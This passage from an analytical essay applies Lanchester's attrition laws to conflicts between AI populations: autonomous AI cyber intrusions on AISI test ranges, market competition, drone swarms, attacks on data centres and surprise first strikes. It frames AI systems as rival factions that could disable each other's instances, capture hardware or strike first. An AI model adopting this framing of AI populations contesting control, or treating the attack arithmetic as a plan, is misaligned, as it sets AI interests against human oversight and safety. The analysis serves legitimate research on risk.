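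They also warn that returns diminish rapidly as tools are added. Adding one tool to ten helps about as much as making each of the ten 10 per cent better. This would be expected if numbers and quality were interchangeable, as they are in the linear law. When detection is unlikely, doubling the number of tools has almost the same effect as doubling the quality of each.

The simulation's tactical results count against using an attrition model at all. When the two sides were equally skilled, the best strategy was to pursue points and ignore the enemy's tools and unused weapons. This is partly because a side never loses points it has scored, as Spey and Rogozinski acknowledge. Still, removing one of many tools does little to help a skilled intruder, and an enemy with two teams and 50 weapons may achieve no more than one with two teams and three weapons. An attacker stealing secrets or model weights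 may have no reason to wear the other side down.

### Can many AI agents replace a better one?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and not deliberately added a way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault stopped its last run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

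Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The older model never succeeded and the newer one always did, which suggests that skill matters more than numbers on this task. More copies of the older model might still have succeeded, however. A model with a one-in-five chance per attempt would fail 12 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time, and 20 more attempts would almost certainly include a success. But if the older model can't carry out some necessary step at all, more copies wouldn't help.

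On AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, success was partly a matter of luck, so numbers could help. The range has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished it in six of ten, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. If attempts are independent, k copies that each succeed with probability p have a combined chance of

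1 − (1 − p)^k

Three copies of the earlier version would therefore succeed at least once about 66 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one copy of the later version.

Copies that share their progress could do much better than copies that work separately. If all 32 steps are equally hard, a 30 per cent chance of finishing implies a 96.3 per cent chance of completing each step. With two copies working separately, there would be a 51 per cent chance that at least one finishes. If the second could instead take over whenever the first failed a step, they would have a 96 per cent chance of finishing. This assumes that failures are random and that the second copy doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

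Average success rates can hide whether extra attempts would help a weaker model match a stronger one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for Sol. If every challenge in a group were equally difficult, Sol would need seven attempts to match one by Astra on the easy group and three on the hard group. But if Sol always solves the same few challenges and never the others, extra attempts add nothing. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, called Elite.

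The gap in skill between models can also widen quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by AISI, which measured the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. This length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a fixed limit on how much text a model could process. At that pace, a side with models nine months out of date can handle tasks only about a quarter as long for the same computing budget. Newer models have since exceeded the trend.

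Repeated attempts would be less useful against live defenders than these figures suggest. AISI notes that its ranges have had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts out every copy of the attacking model. If alerts had no consequences, 100 attempts would have a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one success. With the defender responding, the chance of succeeding before the first alert is at most 50 per cent, however many copies take part. Adding copies doesn't change the odds for each attempt, but a better model can raise the chance of success and lower the chance of an alert.

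### Aimed fire, search or contagion

Attacks on servers with known addresses most resemble aimed fire. An attacker can flood one website with traffic from every machine it has, then switch to another website as soon as the first goes down. But the square law also requires each loss to weaken the victim's own attack. Taking a public website offline usually doesn't do this, because the machines that carry out attacks are usually separate from it and often hidden behind others. The law is more plausible for two AI populations in known data centres, if each instance both attacks and can be attacked directly by the other side.

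Looking for hidden or vulnerable machines is much closer to area search. IPv4, the older and more widely scanned version of the internet's address system, has about 4.3 billion addresses. If 100,000 of them belong to vulnerable machines, a machine that tries 1,000 random addresses each second finds one about every 43 seconds. When only 1,000 vulnerable machines are left, finding one takes about 72 minutes. If both sides search for each other this way, their losses follow the linear law.

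Self-spreading malware follows the rules for contagion and capture, so the share of machines each side starts with can decide the outcome only if several machines must work together to capture another.

Cheap attacks may produce a fourth pattern, the logarithmic law. If an attempt costs $50, both sides may be able to try every weakness they know of in every enemy machine. A side's losses would then depend mostly on how many exposed machines it has and how well it protects them, and very little on the number of attackers.

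The linear law is the best starting assumption for a long cyber conflict between AI populations. It fits searches for hidden machines and the detection of intruders, and it lies between the square law, which might hold among exposed data centres, and the logarithmic law, which might hold when attacks take almost no effort. It would fail where one side can do something the other can't do at all, as may have happened on Zero Energy, because no advantage in numbers could make up for the difference in skill.

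Experiments could test this assumption much as biologists tested ants. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes cyber ranges in which an attacking AI and a defending AI operate at the same time. To measure n, researchers would need agents on both sides that can disable each other, and would have to vary the number of agents while keeping the models the same. They could then calculate n from the change in the ratio of losses.

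## Economic conflict and market share

Firms usually win over each other's customers instead of eliminating them, so the closest military equivalent is capture. Marketing researchers use an equation related to Lanchester's laws to describe advertising, and consultants, mainly in Japan, use the laws themselves to advise firms on how to compete.

### The advertising model

George Kimball, who had studied attrition with Philip Morse during the Second World War, introduced the advertising model. Kimball (1957) wrote in *Some Industrial Applications of Military Operations Research Methods* that it was not obvious, in retrospect, that military methods had suited industrial problems.

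Suppose two firms share a fixed market, with A and B customers, and spend u and v a year on advertising. Each wins customers in proportion to its own spending and to the number of customers its rival has:

dA/dt = a·u·B − b·v·A

dB/dt = b·v·A − a·u·B

Here a is the fraction of B's customers that A wins each year per unit of spending, and b is the reverse. The shares stop changing when a·u·B = b·v·A, which gives

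A/(A + B) = a·u / (a·u + b·v)

A firm's share therefore settles at its effective spending divided by the two firms' combined effective spending. Suppose each million dollars wins 1 per cent of the rival's customers a year, and firm A spends $30 million while firm B spends $10 million. A ends up with three quarters of the market, whatever its starting share, and the gap between its current and final share halves every 1.7 years. If both firms triple their budgets, they reach the same shares three times as fast.

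As B shrinks, A has fewer customers left to win and B has more, so the smaller firm survives. With fixed budgets, each firm's losses depend on its own number of customers, not its rival's. This is the logarithmic law except that lost units change sides, which is the only reason the ratio A/B settles. Despite its name, the model leaves out the main feature of the square law, because a firm's customers don't attack its rival.

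Little (1979), in *Aggregate advertising response models*, extends the model to any number of firms and raises spending to a power, here called e. With two firms, A's share becomes

a·u^e / (a·u^e + b·v^e)

If e is below 1, each extra dollar has less effect than the last. If e is above 1, budgets have only a slight effect until they pass a certain size. Little compared the model with published sales data and found that it reproduced several patterns, such as sales that rise faster than they fall. It didn't reproduce two others: brands often keep selling without advertising, and a gain in sales sometimes fades while the advertising continues.

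Other versions change how losses depend on customers. Huang, Leng and Liang (2012), in *Recent Developments in Dynamic Advertising Research*, describe models, based on one by Sorger, in which a firm's gains depend on the square root of its rival's customers. The ratio of shares then settles at the square of the ratio of effective spending. A firm that spends twice as much as an equally skilled rival gets 80 per cent of the market, compared with 67 per cent in Kimball's model. The square comes from the assumption about customers, not from aimed fire.

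### Cola, beer and cigarettes

Coca-Cola and Pepsi have been the usual test case. Chintagunta and Vilcassim (1992), in *An empirical investigation of advertising strategies in a dynamic duopoly*, estimated the model on the two companies' rivalry from 1968 to 1981 and calculated the spending that would have maximised each company's profits. They used the square root of spending, so e is ½ and a firm that spends twice as much as an equally skilled rival gets only 59 per cent of the market. They assumed the square root, so their study does not measure diminishing returns.

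Much of this research examines how firms choose their budgets. A firm with an open-loop strategy sets its whole spending schedule in advance, while one with a closed-loop strategy adjusts its spending as market shares change. In *Empirical Analysis of Closed-Loop Duopoly Advertising Strategies*, Erickson (1992) studied Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and the brewers Anheuser-Busch and Miller, and found that closed-loop strategies explained their behaviour better than open-loop ones. His estimates also implied that a firm's spending need not rise steadily with its share. According to Huang and colleagues, Fruchter and Kalish also found that closed-loop strategies were closer to practice, and Erickson found in a later study of cereal makers that a model in which firms anticipate their rivals' responses did better than an open-loop model.

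*Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (Maddux, Pagan and colleagues, 2022) used cola data to infer the goals that would best explain firms' spending. The method assumes that each change in a firm's spending roughly improves its position, given what its rival was doing. All these studies test the equation for customers together with the assumption that firms set their budgets rationally, so a good fit supports the combination more than the equation alone.

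*Implementation of F.W. Lanchester's combat model in a supply chain in duopoly* (Chalikias and Skordoulis, 2016) reports that Lanchester's combat models almost exactly match the record of the same two firms in Greece. A close match is easy to get when market shares change slowly, because a forecast of no change would also look good. Comparing one model with another is more informative. *A duopolistic model of dynamic competitive advertising* (Wang and Wu, 2001) adds a term to the Lanchester model for customers who leave a firm without being won by its rival's advertising, and this version forecast better than the original.

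The model also implies that rivals can waste a lot of money. If two equally skilled firms each choose the budget that maximises their steady profits, and e is 1, each spends a quarter of the total profit at stake. Together they spend half the profit on advertising, and the market splits evenly, as it would if each had spent only a dollar. Mesak and Darrat (1993), in *A Competitive Advertising Model*, fitted a modified version to cigarette sales and found signs that firms advertised too much.

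### Taoka's thresholds

The Japanese consultant Nobuo Taoka brought Lanchester's laws into business in the 1960s, according to Culttt's *The New Lanchester Military Strategy for Startups* (2012). His system, called Lanchester strategy, sets three targets for market share, at about 26, 42 and 74 per cent. The 26 per cent target separates weak firms from strong ones, according to the web notes *Lanchester Strategy*. Consultants treat 42 per cent as the mark of a secure leader and 74 per cent as close to a monopoly.

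These figures don't come from Lanchester. Notes by the Japanese writer nishio credit the highest, 73.9 per cent, to Taoka and a co-author. The notes also connect it with a model by Koopman, a mathematician who worked on naval operations research. That model is probably the one behind Morse and Kimball's rule for dividing a force between fighting the enemy and attacking its production.

The following reconstruction is not Taoka's published derivation, but it gives all three figures. Suppose each side's production is proportional to its size, and the best fraction of A's force to send against B's production is

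(2 − (B/A)^(2/3)) / 3

This fraction is zero when A has 26.1 per cent of the combined force, a quarter when A has 41.7 per cent and a half when A has 73.9 per cent. The highest and lowest thresholds add up to 100 per cent, so when A has 73.9 per cent, B has 26.1 per cent and needs its whole force for the fighting.

If the market-share thresholds come from a model of attacks on factories, they do not follow from the square or linear law alone. Under either law, two forces of equal quality have only one threshold, at 50 per cent. In the advertising model, any market share can last as long as the firms maintain their budgets. Applying the thresholds to a market also requires treating all of a firm's rivals as one enemy and the firm's share of sales as its share of the fighting force. Even with those assumptions, nothing in the formula changes abruptly at 41.7 per cent.

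The best direct evidence is also unfavourable. *Lanchester market structures* (Campbell and Roberts, 1986) used PIMS, a large database of business results, to examine the market types that Japanese consultants had defined with Lanchester's models, from monopoly to a market of many small firms. Markets with a dominant firm were supposed to be more stable than the others, but the data refuted this. Movements between types looked like a Markov process, in which the chance of each change depends only on the current type of market.

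The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) instead held that a stable market has at most three significant competitors, each typically half the size of the next larger one. Their shares would then be about 57, 29 and 14 per cent. The third firm's share would be well below Taoka's minimum, but BCG's rule still counts the market as stable. BCG reasoned that a firm with a larger share gains experience faster and so has lower costs, and this mechanism can be measured.

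### Advice to large and small firms

Masafumi Fukunaga, a consultant who teaches Lanchester strategy, explains its advice in a series for the Bugin Regional Economic Research Institute. Small firms should choose contests that follow the linear law, make their products different from the leader's and concentrate their resources. Large firms should choose contests that follow the square law and match whatever their rivals do. Fukunaga's example of a firm that matched its rivals is Matsushita, now Panasonic, which people in the electronics industry mocked for copying.

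Copying rivals makes sense for a market leader under any law with an exponent above zero, because it brings the ratio of b to a back towards 1, so that size decides the outcome. The strategy-stealing assumption relies on the same idea.

The advice to small firms is less consistent, because concentration gives no advantage under the linear law. It helps only if something other than the linear law applies within the chosen market.

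In the advertising model, suppose B spreads $4 million evenly over four equal regions, and A, equally skilled, has $1 million. If e is 1 and A also spreads its money evenly, it gets 20 per cent of the whole market. If it spends everything in one region, it gets half of that region, or 12.5 per cent of the whole. If e is 2, spreading gives A only 6 per cent, so concentration is better. The break-even value of e is about 1.4. A small firm should therefore concentrate when small budgets are ineffective, for example because customers won't buy a photocopier without a repair service nearby. Culttt recounts that Taoka advised Canon to establish itself in one part of the British photocopier market before challenging Xerox more widely, but gives no figures to show whether this caused Canon's success.

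Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006), which questions the use of the square law in business, gives the example of a Japanese sporting-goods retailer. The firm had three shops in Tokyo's Kanda district when a follower of Lanchester strategy advised it not to expand to other cities too early, so it opened its next four in Kanda as well. It had about 60 per cent of the district's floor space and about 60 per cent of its sales, as one would expect if sales were proportional to floor space. If sales were proportional to the square of floor space, and two equal rivals had the rest of the space, the firm would have had 82 per cent of sales. This success story for a strategy based on the square law therefore appears to fit a linear law better, although one shopping district can't settle the exponent.

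Some advice also relies on a false analogy with the square law. An article in the Korean Dicon Report explains that a force half the size of its opponent needs weapons four times as good, and applies this reasoning to market share. The analogy fails because a firm with half its rival's share may have the larger advertising budget, and its customers don't protect one another from being won over.

### AI populations as competitors

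Two populations of AI systems could compete for customers, investment and hardware without attacking each other. The advertising model would apply most directly to customers, who can switch back. A population that lost most of its customers could recover if its service improved or its budget grew, as long as it still had the hardware and money to operate.

Fixed budgets are a poor assumption, however, if the populations live on what they earn. Suppose each spends the same fraction, m, of its revenue on winning customers, and revenue is proportional to customers. Then u = m·A and v = m·B, and

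dA/dt = m^e·A·B·(a·A^(e−1) − b·B^(e−1))

This equation has the same form as the one for captured units, with e as the numbers exponent. If e is ½, both populations survive, and one that is 10 per cent better at winning customers ends up with 55 per cent of them. If e is 1, the better population eventually takes the whole market. If e is greater than 1, a population with an early lead can beat a better rival.

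Scale can raise the exponent if lower costs let a larger population spend more per customer, because its budget then grows faster than its customer base. But when e is ½, spending per customer would have to double with each doubling of customers for the exponent to reach 1. Erickson's finding that spending need not rise with share is another reason not to assume that leads compound.

Hardware works differently because everyone who buys chips at the same price gets them in proportion to the money spent. Let x be A's share of all chips, and suppose each side spends its income on new ones. If income is proportional to hardware raised to the power n, A's share of new chips is

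a·xⁿ / (a·xⁿ + b·(1 − x)ⁿ)

where a and b measure how well each side turns hardware into income. The same curve described defensive software that spreads between machines. With n = 1, the side that earns more per chip gains ground, but slowly. Suppose a fifth of all chips wear out and are replaced each year, and the side with 40 per cent of them earns 10 per cent more per chip. It needs about 43 years to reach 60 per cent. If the total stock also doubles every year, it needs about nine and a half years, because new purchases soon outnumber the old chips.

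The linear law is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for buying hardware, and an exponent below 1 is more likely for competition over customers. An exponent above 1 would require income per chip to rise with scale, which could happen if a larger population trained better models and spread the cost over more customers. A shortage of profitable work would lower the exponent. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for rival AI populations.

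These equations all omit several features of such a competition. Investors can fund a losing side for years, so its spending may not reflect its customers or hardware. Nguyen and Shi point out in *Competitive advertising strategies and market-size dynamics* that Lanchester models usually assume a market of fixed size. The market for AI services is growing, so both populations could expand at once. Huang and colleagues found no Lanchester advertising model that included prices, but a population that can run cheap copies of itself might compete mainly by cutting prices. Chip sellers, banks and governments could also exclude one side with a single decision, whereas the equations describe gradual attrition.

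Bankruptcy could create a real threshold in market share. Suppose a population earns $250 million a year before fixed costs, spends $100 million on winning customers and needs $200 million to keep its models competitive. It loses $50 million a year and survives only while someone covers the loss. If the money stops, its creditors may sell its chips to its rival, and a contest that had left both sides in business ends in capture. The share at which this happens depends on costs and on investors' patience, so it would vary between markets.

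## Drones, robots and simulated armies

A physical conflict between two AI populations would probably involve drones and other robots. Military analysts have applied the square law to robotic aircraft, and some conclude that a large force of cheap aircraft can defeat a small force of excellent ones.

### 300 fighters against 950 drones

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation report. Robotic aircraft need no ejection seats, life support or trained pilots, so an air force could store them for years, like missiles, and accept losing many of them. In the report's example, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes it, 950 cheaper drones defeat 300 autonomous fighters despite the fighters' nine-to-one advantage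 in effectiveness.

Let A be the 950 drones and B the 300 fighters, with a = 1 and b = 9. Under the square law, the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, and the fighters' is 9 × 300², or 810,000, so the drones win with about 304 left. Under the linear law, the strengths are 950 and 2,700, so the fighters win with about 194 left. The drones win only if the exponent on numbers is above 1.91.

Under the square law, the fighters at first destroy 2.8 drones for each fighter lost, and they average 2.2 over the whole battle. ScienceBlog describes their advantage as nine kills for every loss, but that would imply the linear law and a victory for the fighters. Kearney and Martin's approximation for random losses gives the drones about a 93 per cent chance of winning, whereas the article says they would win every time.

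The report compares Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. The jet was roughly nine times as lethal, so under the square law, three Mustangs per jet would have cancelled its advantage. This calculation assumes the square law, and testing the law would require records of how the jets' kills per loss changed with the number of Mustangs they met. Losses in the Battle of Britain were consistent with the linear law, under which the jets would win when outnumbered three to one.

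### What the cheaper aircraft cost

The report's case for quantity also rests on price. A crewed Chinese J-20 would cost about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, the 950 drones would cost two thirds as much as the 300 fighters. A buyer could get 1,410 drones for the price of the 300 fighters, and that many drones would win at any exponent above 1.42.

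| Numbers exponent | Where the exponent comes from | Drones needed to match 300 fighters | Cost relative to the fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Square law | 900 | 64% |
| 1.6 | RAND simulations that Paul Davis describes | 1,184 | 84% |
| 1.5 | Osipov's larger battles | 1,298 | 92% |
| 1 | Linear law | 2,700 | 191% |
| 0.7 | Hartley's range of battles | 6,923 | 491% |

The case for cheap aircraft is therefore stronger at equal cost than in the battle of 300 against 950, but it still depends on an exponent well above 1. It also combines figures from different pairs of aircraft. The nine-to-one advantage comes from comparing a jet and a propeller aircraft of the 1940s, while the price ratio is between a robotic aircraft and a modern crewed one.

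Heitzenrater and colleagues think nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage anyone can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an earlier RAND analysis with an advantage of 27 to 1. Against 300 aircraft that good, the side with cheaper drones would need 1,559 of them even under the square law, which is more than it could buy by spending the same amount as its opponent.

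The purchase price also leaves out the cost of support. The Mitchell Institute (2026) points out that an aircraft that looks inexpensive may need tankers, forward bases and fighter escorts. If this support doubled the cost of each drone but not of each fighter, equal spending would buy 705 drones, and the fighters would win under both laws.

Norman Augustine, a US defence official, found in 1979 that the unit cost of new fighters had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910, according to CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*. With a fixed budget, a tenfold rise in price cuts the number of aircraft to a tenth. To keep the force as strong as before, each aircraft must then be ten times as effective under the linear law and 100 times as effective under the square law.

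Decoys could matter more than price or the exponent. Heitzenrater and colleagues expect armies to use AI for "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys and fake radio traffic to confuse the enemy. Suppose the 950 drones hide among 9,500 electronic decoys. The fighters can't tell the decoys from drones, and shooting at decoys doesn't reduce their number. Only one shot in 11 is then aimed at a real drone, and that proportion falls as drones are destroyed. If the fighters have no decoys, the drones win with about 911 left. If both sides hide equally well among very large numbers of decoys, the linear law applies, and the fighters win.

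### Salvos and active defences

Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of fire. A warship, however, may launch only a few missiles, each accurate enough to do great damage, and the target can shoot some of them down. Hughes's *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992) therefore proposed a separate model. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) describes a salvo exchange as a series of pulses of combat power, each of which the defenders reduce before it does damage.

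Suppose each A ship fires m accurate missiles per salvo, shoots down d incoming ones and can fight until it takes h hits. Let m′, d′ and h′ be the same quantities for B. If both sides fire at once, the numbers of ships they lose are

B's losses = (m·A − d′·B) / h′

A's losses = (m′·B − d·A) / h

Losses can't fall below zero or exceed the size of the force. Suppose 12 ships meet ten identical ones. Each ship fires three missiles and shoots down two, and two hits disable a ship. The larger fleet fires 36 missiles, of which 16 get through and disable eight ships. The smaller fleet fires 30, of which six get through and disable three. After one salvo, the larger fleet has nine ships left and the smaller has two.

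If the larger fleet has 15 ships, its defences stop all 30 missiles, and it disables the entire smaller fleet without losing a ship. Under the square law, it would have about 11 ships left.

Hughes compares fleets by their fractional exchange ratio, the fraction of B's force that A destroys divided by the fraction of A's force that B destroys. In Bracken's form of Lanchester's laws, this ratio is (a/b)·(A/B)ⁿ. The salvo equations have no fixed exponent, but the same comparison gives an approximate one for nearly equal fleets of identical ships:

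n = 2m / (m − d)

This formula follows from Hughes's equations but is not his own. With no defences, d is zero and n is 2, as in the square law. If each ship fires three missiles and shoots down two, n is 6. A 10 per cent lead in ships then improves the exchange ratio by 79 per cent, compared with 21 per cent under the square law.

Extra ships are so valuable in this model because each one adds offensive fire, defensive fire and capacity to absorb hits. Hughes found that a fleet with half as many ships as its opponent needs twice as much of all three per ship to match it.

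But a larger fleet is not always safer. Suppose eight ships meet five, and each ship fires four missiles, shoots down one incoming missile and is disabled by a single hit. Under the square law, the eight would win with about six ships left. In the salvo model, the five can disable all eight with one salvo if they fire first. If both sides fire at once, every ship is disabled. Hughes concluded that results become unstable as striking power grows relative to the ability to survive.

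The salvo model has not predicted battles any better than Lanchester's laws. Hughes noted that fleets had not yet tested missile combat in action. He also cited a thesis by T. R. Beall, who checked simple equations for continuous and salvo fire against past naval battles. The equations could reproduce a battle when Beall supplied the actual hit rates, the choice of targets and the times at which each ship opened fire. No model, however complex, could reproduce it without those inputs.

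Later versions add chance and concealment. In *Salvo Combat With Area Fire*, Armstrong describes a model by Mahon in which a naval force fights truck-mounted missile launchers that have no active defences but are partly hidden. Armstrong also tested a version with random losses in 486 scenarios. It generally performed very well, but was less accurate when missiles tended to succeed or fail together, as drones that all run the same software might.

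### When a drone is a salvo

*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Erik Davis, 2025) argues that drone attacks in Ukraine are salvos rather than continuous fire. A drone steers towards its target after launch, and the defender can intercept it. A drone operator can attack an approaching American M1A2 tank six times before the tank's gun is in range. If each attack has a one in ten chance of success, the operator has a 47 per cent chance of stopping the tank in that time.

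Massing tanks against such an operator may only provide more targets. Erik Davis therefore expects armies to disperse within reach of enemy drones and concentrate briefly to take or defend an objective. He applies Hughes's equations to the dispersed phase and Lanchester's to the concentrated one. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) also accepts that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces, but thinks drone swarms could restore the attacker's chances if commanders have a clear plan for using them.

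According to Erik Davis's article, an army can build more than 130 small drones for the cost of one Javelin anti-tank missile, and at a one in ten success rate they would score about 13 hits. This calculation assumes that hits are proportional to the number of drones. If the defences can shoot down only a fixed number of drones, hits rise more than proportionally.

Suppose a defence can stop 80 drones. If 100 attack, 20 get through, and if 200 attack, 120 get through, six times as many. If the defence instead stops 80 per cent of drones, however many arrive, doubling the attack only doubles the number that get through, from 20 to 40.

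A fixed limit is plausible when the defenders run short of interceptors or time. A laser that needs five seconds for each drone can destroy at most 12 in a minute, whether 12 or 100 are approaching. Hock and Weinberg (2025) warn in *Modelling performance of uncrewed autonomous system swarms against directed energy weapon systems* that large numbers of drones can overwhelm the systems that defend a valuable target.

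Researchers would need the numbers launched and shot down in many attacks of different sizes against similar defences to distinguish between the two patterns. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* cites a Russian claim that 77.7 per cent of Lancet attack drones had hit their targets in Ukraine by mid-2024. Even if that overall rate is accurate, it doesn't show whether a drone in a large attack was more likely to hit than a drone on its own. Reports that small drones caused half of Russia's T-90 tank losses have the same limitation.

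### A swarm against a layered defence

*Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (2026), by Randow, Allaire and colleagues at the US Military Academy at West Point, models an attack in which position matters. In the model, a swarm moves along a line towards a target. Defending drones meet the swarm and chase it, while static defences fire at whatever comes within range. The attackers never shoot back, but a defending drone may be lost in destroying an attacker.

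If every weapon can reach the whole battlefield, the model reduces to

dA/dt = −b·A·B − s·A

dB/dt = −a·A·B

Here A is the size of the attacking swarm, B is the number of defending drones and s is the rate at which the static defences destroy attackers. The ratio a/b is the number of defending drones used up for each attacker they destroy.

Without static defences, s is zero and the linear law holds, because each kill costs a fixed number of defenders. With static defences, dividing and integrating gives

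a·A − b·B − s·ln B = constant

which mixes the linear and logarithmic laws. Suppose the attacking and defending swarms are the same size, each kill by a defending drone costs one drone, and the static defences are as effective as the drones are at the start. About 57 per cent of the defending drones then remain when the attackers are gone. Without the static defences, the two swarms would destroy each other.

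When the defenders' weapons have limited range, some attackers get past them. In one set of simulations where defending drones could attack repeatedly, about 55 per cent of the attackers survived static defences alone, about 10 per cent survived defending drones alone, and about 6 per cent survived the two combined. The drones did better than the static defences because in the model they can follow the attackers, whereas a static weapon stops firing once the attackers are out of range.

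The best place to intercept the attackers is less clear when each defending drone can be used only once. Intercepting early gives the drones more time to fight but uses them up sooner, while intercepting later lets the static defences destroy some of the attackers first. Randow and colleagues found that moving the interception point could therefore help or harm the defence, depending on its original position.

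The model leaves out saturation. Its static defences destroy the same fraction of a swarm of 1,000 as of a swarm of ten, so they never run out of missiles or time. Randow and colleagues present their results as illustrations and did not fit the model to combat data. The linear law follows from the assumption of a fixed exchange ratio, so the model isn't independent evidence that real swarms obey that law.

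### Armies in software

Computer games avoid the problem of missing records, because a researcher can repeat a battle thousands of times with identical units. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015) adapted Lanchester's laws to predict battles in the strategy game *StarCraft*, and learned the strength of each unit type from simulated fights. Their program could then decide whether to attack or retreat without simulating each battle first.

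The exponent is easy to measure with identical units because a and b are equal. If 20 units fight 10 to the finish, about 17 survive at n = 2, 15 at n = 1.5 and 10 at n = 1. Repeating the test with 200 against 100 would show whether crowding lowers the exponent as armies grow. Changing the units' range or adding obstacles would show how much each matters.

The answer would still depend on the game's rules, as it did in Lymbery and colleagues' simulations. If a game lets units shoot through each other from any distance, an exponent near 2 is not evidence about drones.

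### Which law fits physical conflict

The square law is most plausible for robots that can all see and shoot at each other, survive their own attacks and quickly find new targets. Few real air battles seem to have met these conditions, and decoys would make them harder to meet.

The linear law is a better starting assumption for drones that destroy themselves to hit other drones, because the exchange ratio is fixed if each attack has the same chance of success. The exponent would rise if drones attacking together confused or overwhelmed their targets, and fall if several drones often chose the same target.

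Attacks on defended sites fit Hughes's model better than either law. Up to the number of drones the defences can stop, extra drones only use up interceptors. Just above that number, a few more drones can multiply the damage. Once there are enough to destroy the whole site, any more are wasted. An average exponent would hide these thresholds.

These judgments are based more on how the weapons work than on measured losses. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* observes that people often cite swarming as an important future capability without understanding much about what is possible today.

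### Factories, links and data centres

A lead in computing power helps a side in a physical fight only if that side can turn it into working robots, which takes factories, materials and electricity as well as software. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight bottlenecks that slow the US military's adoption of AI.

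Some types of machine can be built much faster than others. Ukraine can afford to make four million drones a year, according to Erik Davis, and one Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 a month. Layton argues in *The New Heterogenous Air Force Model* (2026) that factories build modern crewed aircraft too slowly to replace losses before a major war is decided. In a long war, a side with cheap drones could therefore lose most of its initial force and still win by building more.

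Many drones also depend on computers elsewhere. Erik Davis calculates that a small drone could carry an Nvidia H100 chip and a spare battery, but would have enough power to run the chip for only about ten seconds. Most drones instead send data to a ground station for analysis, some through a fibre-optic cable. If a side has 10,000 drones but enough computing power and working links to guide only 2,000 at once, its fighting strength is closer to 2,000. Better batteries and more efficient chips would reduce this dependence.

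The data centres behind such a force are fixed targets. Suppose each has defences that can stop 80 drones, and 20 hits would shut it down. An attacker then needs 100 accurate drones per data centre, whether it holds 10,000 chips or 100,000. Adding chips to an existing data centre lets the owner run more AI instances but doesn't make the building harder to disable.

Dispersing the chips helps less if the defences have to be divided too. Shutting down ten such data centres would take about 1,000 drones. If the owner spread the same chips and interceptors over 20 buildings, and each still took 20 hits to disable, the total would rise only to about 1,200. Disabling one building would take 60 drones instead of 100, but would shut down only half as many chips.

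An attacker could stop every instance in a data centre without destroying the chips, by hitting the power supply or cooling. Most of the hardware would remain intact, but the owner would have to repair the site before restarting the instances. Similarly, Hughes estimated that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action.

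## Surprise, shared flaws and hidden allegiance among AI systems

Lanchester's equations assume that each side loses units gradually, and that those units are separate fighters whose loyalties everyone knows. A conflict between AI populations could violate both assumptions. For example, an attack that cuts the power to a data centre can stop thousands of instances in the same second. The conflict could also end in a bargain before either side loses anything.

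### The first blow

If A disables a fraction f of B's instances before B can respond, B enters the fight with a strength of

b·((1 − f)·B)ⁿ

and the equations apply from there. A blow that disables 30 per cent of a force leaves it with 49 per cent of its strength under the square law and 70 per cent under the linear law. Suppose the two sides have equal numbers, but A's instances are half as effective. To draw level, A has to disable 29 per cent of B's instances by surprise under the square law and 50 per cent under the linear law. If f is close to 1, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the equations have nothing left to describe.

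It is unclear whether AI makes such a blow likely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's, and finds no single answer for the whole field.

AI's speed and its ability to supply expert labour are two reasons to expect a decisive first blow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks", in which AI compromises systems within minutes, before human defenders can respond. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic results, chiefly because experts are scarce, and that AI eases this shortage.

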